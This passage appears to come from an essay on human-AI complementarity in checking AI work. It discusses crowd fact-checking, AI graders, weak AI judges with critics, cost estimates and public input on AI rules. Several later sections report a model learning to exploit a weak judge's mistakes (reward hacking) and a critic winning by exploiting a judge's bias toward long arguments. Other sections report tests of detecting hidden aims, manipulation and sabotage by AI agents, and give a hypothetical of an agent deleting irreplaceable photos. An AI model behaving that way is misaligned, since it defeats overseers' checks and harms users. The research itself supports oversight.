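Community Notes is the only one of these projects in which a crowd's judgment directly decides whether the public sees an AI system's work. It is also the least like a game, which suggests that people will keep judging AI output without points if they care about the result. But each piece of work they judge is very small. Li and Bakker's AI notes averaged 36 words and one or two links, and a rater could often check one by opening a source. Even so, more than half of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than the 10 ratings effectively needed for publication.

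The bridging rule would be harder to apply to a proof or a program. It relies on people who rate many items and disagree in a stable pattern, but strangers reading a proof may not disagree that way and may instead share the same gaps in knowledge. The rule could help more where people's interests conflict. For example, a claim that a product is safe could be accepted only if both the developer's customers and its competitors agree with it.

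## Which checks still need people when AI systems can do the checking?

AI systems can check work for far less money than people charge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had three administrative assistants with no special training in writing each grade 47 student essays. Each assistant took about five hours and cost $300. The AI model GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for 19 cents, and its grades were slightly closer to those of experts. Even at the rate Prolific recommends, about $16 an hour including its fee, a person would have cost about 420 times as much as GPT-4.1. Three graders are a tiny sample, but a larger one would be very unlikely to close such a large price gap.

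AI systems compete with experts too. In tests from 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that the best model identified the actual error in 80% of flawed medical answers, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. On questions about surgery, three clinicians voting together did about as well as the best model (85% and 82%). A crowd therefore has to improve on a checker that costs under a cent per item and is often more accurate than any member of the crowd. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone.

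### Sending people the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind tested complementarity on fact-checking (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Trained raters established whether each of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users was accurate. The AI checker, a version of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

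The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Letting people see the AI's search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%.

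The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller. Some participants in the last experiment had also practiced in earlier experiments.

Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best combined result.

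Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also studied fact-checking and found that both automation and human judgment were valuable. But once the AI decided some cases on its own, showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing.

### When the AI's help misleads people

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Without help, individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a clear difference.

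Many of the others failed because people relied on the AI too much. When participants saw its verdict and reasoning along with the evidence, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with about 71% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it had judged wrongly. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect. Quotations and search results helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Having the AI argue for both verdicts didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

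Warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

Practice seems to have helped more than money. In a later round, unaided people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of that gain may have come from weaker participants dropping out, but it is still encouraging for a game, which would need people to come back. In the later round, though, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. An organizer would have to keep testing whether the help still works as the crowd improves.

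### Do people catch what AI misses?

Results on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 untrained people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long stories, facts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%. That is about four more questions than the AI got right alone, and the study was much too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

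On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence did little to help find those questions. On the questions where the AI was least sure, unaided individuals were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, the reverse of the DeepMind result.

The same figures show that people were right on about 29% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 50% of all questions, so they tended to get the same questions wrong as the AI. The correlation between their errors was roughly 0.3. In Kohli's three main tests, the average error correlation between pairs of AI models was between 0.33 and 0.39. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a vote by untrained people is only slightly more independent of an AI checker than a second AI would be. The vote is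 also less accurate and much more expensive than a second AI.

In all three tests, the best single AI model matched or beat Kohli's panel of nine, which was worth only about two independent votes. Using models from different companies didn't prevent shared mistakes, since the two models with the most similar mistakes came from Anthropic and Google. In one test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People who check only the items on which AI models disagree would never see these shared mistakes.

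### Weak AI judges and stronger models

Developers also want cheap AI models to judge more capable ones, a job that oversight games would give to people. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In one condition, a strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the other, a critic also examined the answer and was free to agree with it.

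The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models, where the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. It made no clear difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. An answer, a critique and a verdict could therefore be a cheap alternative to a crowd, although this result comes from only five pairs and two tasks with answers that a computer could check.

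A weak AI judge can become less reliable once a developer uses it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, unchanging AI judge approved its solutions. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy began to fall, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Also training the model to act as a critic largely prevented this. Its best accuracy was then 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was rewarded for answers known to be correct.

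However, the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Using human judges instead is not a simple fix, since models can learn to exploit human approval too.

### Four checks and who should do them

Untrained people are a better fit for some oversight tasks than for others:

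| Check | Who should do most of the work | Who should decide the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a source supports a sentence | AI systems | Untrained people, or experts if the source is technical |
| Whether a formal statement says what its authors meant | Experts with AI help | The authors |
| Whether an agent's action exceeded what its user asked | Software and AI systems | The user or untrained people for everyday tasks, experts for technical ones |
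| Whether an outcome is acceptable to those affected | The people affected | The same people, by a vote or another public process |

When sentences are checked against their sources, software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, and an AI system can judge most of the sentences. Untrained people are useful for the rest because the task takes only ordinary reading skills. In the DeepMind experiment, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences when they could see the AI's quotations. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on simple questions that one search could answer, while the AI was good at combining several facts. Crowds should therefore get sentences that depend on a single readable passage. They should not see the AI's verdict.

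**Formal statements.** Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works and writes that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the original items. An AI system can search for absurd programs like this one, and a proof checker can confirm that they satisfy the statement. Someone who knows what the programmer wanted must then decide whether the statement needs changing. Almost anyone could do that for a sorting program, but in research mathematics, even understanding the example may take years of training. In Xu and colleagues' study, the participants' majority vote was right on 44% of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68% for the AI, so there is little reason to expect a general crowd to help with such statements.

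**Agents' actions.** If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $400 on a flight, software can block a more expensive booking. A request to free up space on a laptop is harder to turn into a rule. But if the agent deletes the only copy of the family photos, most people will see that it went too far, even without knowing how the agent works.

Xu and colleagues' tests of deception offer some indirect evidence about which checks still need people. In 60 conversations where an AI might have had a hidden aim, the people's vote was right on 50 and the AI was right on 49. People were better at noticing manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In 64 cases of possible sabotage by AI agents, people were right on 27 and the AI was right on 37.

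The AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on these tests, so an organizer would need another way to choose cases for people. One option is to send them every action that deletes something, spends money or shares private information. Participants should also see the request and the actions together. When the AI divided the suspicious conversations into subtasks, it asked people about topics such as the gardening advice, but never whether the AI in the conversations was behaving suspiciously. Dividing the work this way did not improve accuracy at detecting deception.

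People are still needed to judge which outcomes are acceptable. A lower speed limit on Mill Road, for example, may prevent accidents but make journeys longer. Traffic engineers and AI systems can estimate both effects, but they can't settle whether the road's residents and drivers should accept the tradeoff. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences.

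An AI system might learn to predict how residents would vote, but someone would need real votes to test the predictions, and residents may want to make the decision themselves even if the predictions are accurate. The right participants are the people who would live with the outcome, and they may be quite different from the people who enjoy an online game.

### Fewer general annotators, and a case for the public

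AI developers have been moving away from general annotators, who label and correct AI outputs without special expertise. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of them. xAI said it would instead hire many more specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine. The following month, Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI, said it paid them an average of more than $85 an hour. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues wrote that training in areas that are hard to check automatically, such as creative writing, relies substantially on expert labels, AI ratings, or both.

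This makes sense if the only goal is accuracy, because as models improve at everyday tasks, more of their remaining mistakes are in material that a general annotator can't judge. But a doctor who can tell whether medical advice is correct has no special authority to decide whether an AI system should put a patient's freedom ahead of their safety. Many people would reject a rule on such a question if only a few companies and their specialists had chosen it, even if the system followed it well.

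In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried to involve the public in such choices. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. This model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's own rules, and it showed less social bias. The participants came from a single country, and Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into training. Still, the public could choose the rules without any expertise. AI systems can increasingly do the separate job of checking thousands of outputs against those rules.

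### What a fact-checking scheme would cost

Suppose an organizer wants to check 10,000 sentences, roughly the number of claims in 200 reports like the one on the speed limit. An AI system gives ten verdicts on each sentence at 0.4 cents per verdict, the price per essay in Dev and colleagues' comparison. 14.6% of the sentences are uncertain, as in the DeepMind experiment. Five untrained people judge each uncertain sentence using the AI's quotations, and one in ten of the questions they see is a gold question.

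With such help, Jain and colleagues' participants gave about 14.8 answers an hour. At that speed, the crowd would need 548 hours, costing about $8,800 at $16 an hour. Three experts would also have to answer each of 100 gold questions, which would add about $1,700 if they worked at the same speed for $85 an hour.

The table compares this scheme with the alternatives. Without AI help, people worked faster, at about 25 answers an hour.

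| Scheme | Cost for 10,000 sentences | Accuracy in the DeepMind experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $400 | 87.7% |
| AI, then five untrained people on uncertain sentences | $10,900 | 91.3% |
| AI, then one expert on uncertain sentences | $8,800 | Not measured |
| Five untrained people on every sentence, without AI help | $37,000 | 80.6% |
| One expert on every sentence | $57,400 | Not measured |

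The cost estimates are rough and leave out software and management. An AI checker that searches the web would cost more than one that only grades essays, but at ten times the price it would still be the cheapest option.

Adding the crowd to the AI would remove about 360 errors for an extra $10,500, or $29 per error. That could be worthwhile for reports that a council will act on, but hardly for casual chatbot answers. A newer AI checker would probably make fewer mistakes, leaving the crowd less to correct.

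Having several people check each sentence cancels most of the savings from their low pay. Five people at $16 an hour cost $80, almost as much as one expert at $85, and with the gold questions added, the crowd costs more than the expert. A paid crowd is cheaper only if each sentence needs fewer answers, for example if checking stops once the first few people agree. A crowd could also make sense if experts are too scarce to hire.

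The gold questions would also give weak protection if participants didn't stay long. Someone who gives 28 answers, the most that Jain and colleagues counted per person in several of their experiments, would see only about three gold questions. A person who guessed would get all three right one time in eight.

Using volunteers or players would save the $8,800 in pay. If each gave 77 minutes, the average for volunteers in the Zooniverse projects, the organizer would need about 430 of them for every 10,000 sentences. The organizer would also need a game or website that they wanted to use.

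Whichever scheme the organizer chooses, they should spend part of the budget on checking sentences in which the AI has high confidence. An expert could check a random sample of 300 for about $1,700. If the AI is wrong on about 8% of such sentences, as in the DeepMind experiment, the organizer could use the sample to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.
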